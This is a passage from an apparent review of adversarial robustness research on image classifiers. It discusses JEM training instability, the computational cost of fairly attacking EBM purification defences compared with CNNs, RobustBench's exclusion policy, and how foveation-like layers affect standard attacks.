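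For JEM, unstable training is a better-documented problem. Knopov's four failed runs diverged after the learning rate had reached its lowest planned value, so lowering it on schedule didn't prevent the failure. In the two of these runs with a complete log, test accuracy fell from over 90% to between 12% and 24%. A group comparing several robust JEMs has to expect failed runs, and training a JEM already takes many times as much computation as training an ordinary classifier.

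Knopov says this instability motivates the search for better samplers, and that new architectures and samplers compete on the quality of generated images. This probably leaves less effort for studying robustness, though Knopov doesn't claim so.

### The cost of a fair attack

Evaluation time differs most for EBM purification. Du and colleagues report that standard evaluation takes 13 minutes per image. At that rate, 1,000 images would take nine days and the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images about 90 days.

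A CNN takes far less time to attack. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, two APGD attacks on 50 images took 17 seconds in total, or about a third of a second per image. The target was a WideResNet-28-10, the same type of classifier that Du and colleagues placed behind their purifier. The 13 minutes is about 2,300 times the CNN's time per image. The hardware may have differed, and the demonstration did not include FAB and Square, but these differences are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

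Du and colleagues say that many researchers "shy away" from white-box attacks on such defences because of memory limits. They don't support this with a survey, but many earlier evaluations used approximate gradients to save memory. Computing time remains a limit even with checkpointing, and Du and colleagues tested diffusion purifiers on only 100 ImageNet images.

Croce and colleagues also restrict which defences RobustBench accepts, because adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and don't follow a standard procedure. They add that the excluded defences often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. This policy makes the scores more reliable, but it keeps purification defences off the leaderboard, which may give groups working on them less reason to study robustness.

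Spatial changes to a CNN avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers can add a denoising block or a blur filter as one more layer, or put retina-like sampling before the first layer. They usually need to retrain the network, but they can start from an established recipe. If the new step is differentiable and deterministic, PGD and AutoAttack run without modification and take little longer than on the original CNN.

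The same convenience can apply to ViTs. FDT's foveation module adds only about 0.15 million parameters to DeiT-S's 21.7 million, and when FDT processes all tokens, standard attacks work on it much as they do on DeiT-S. But a fair test needs an adaptive attack when the fixation module skips most tokens.
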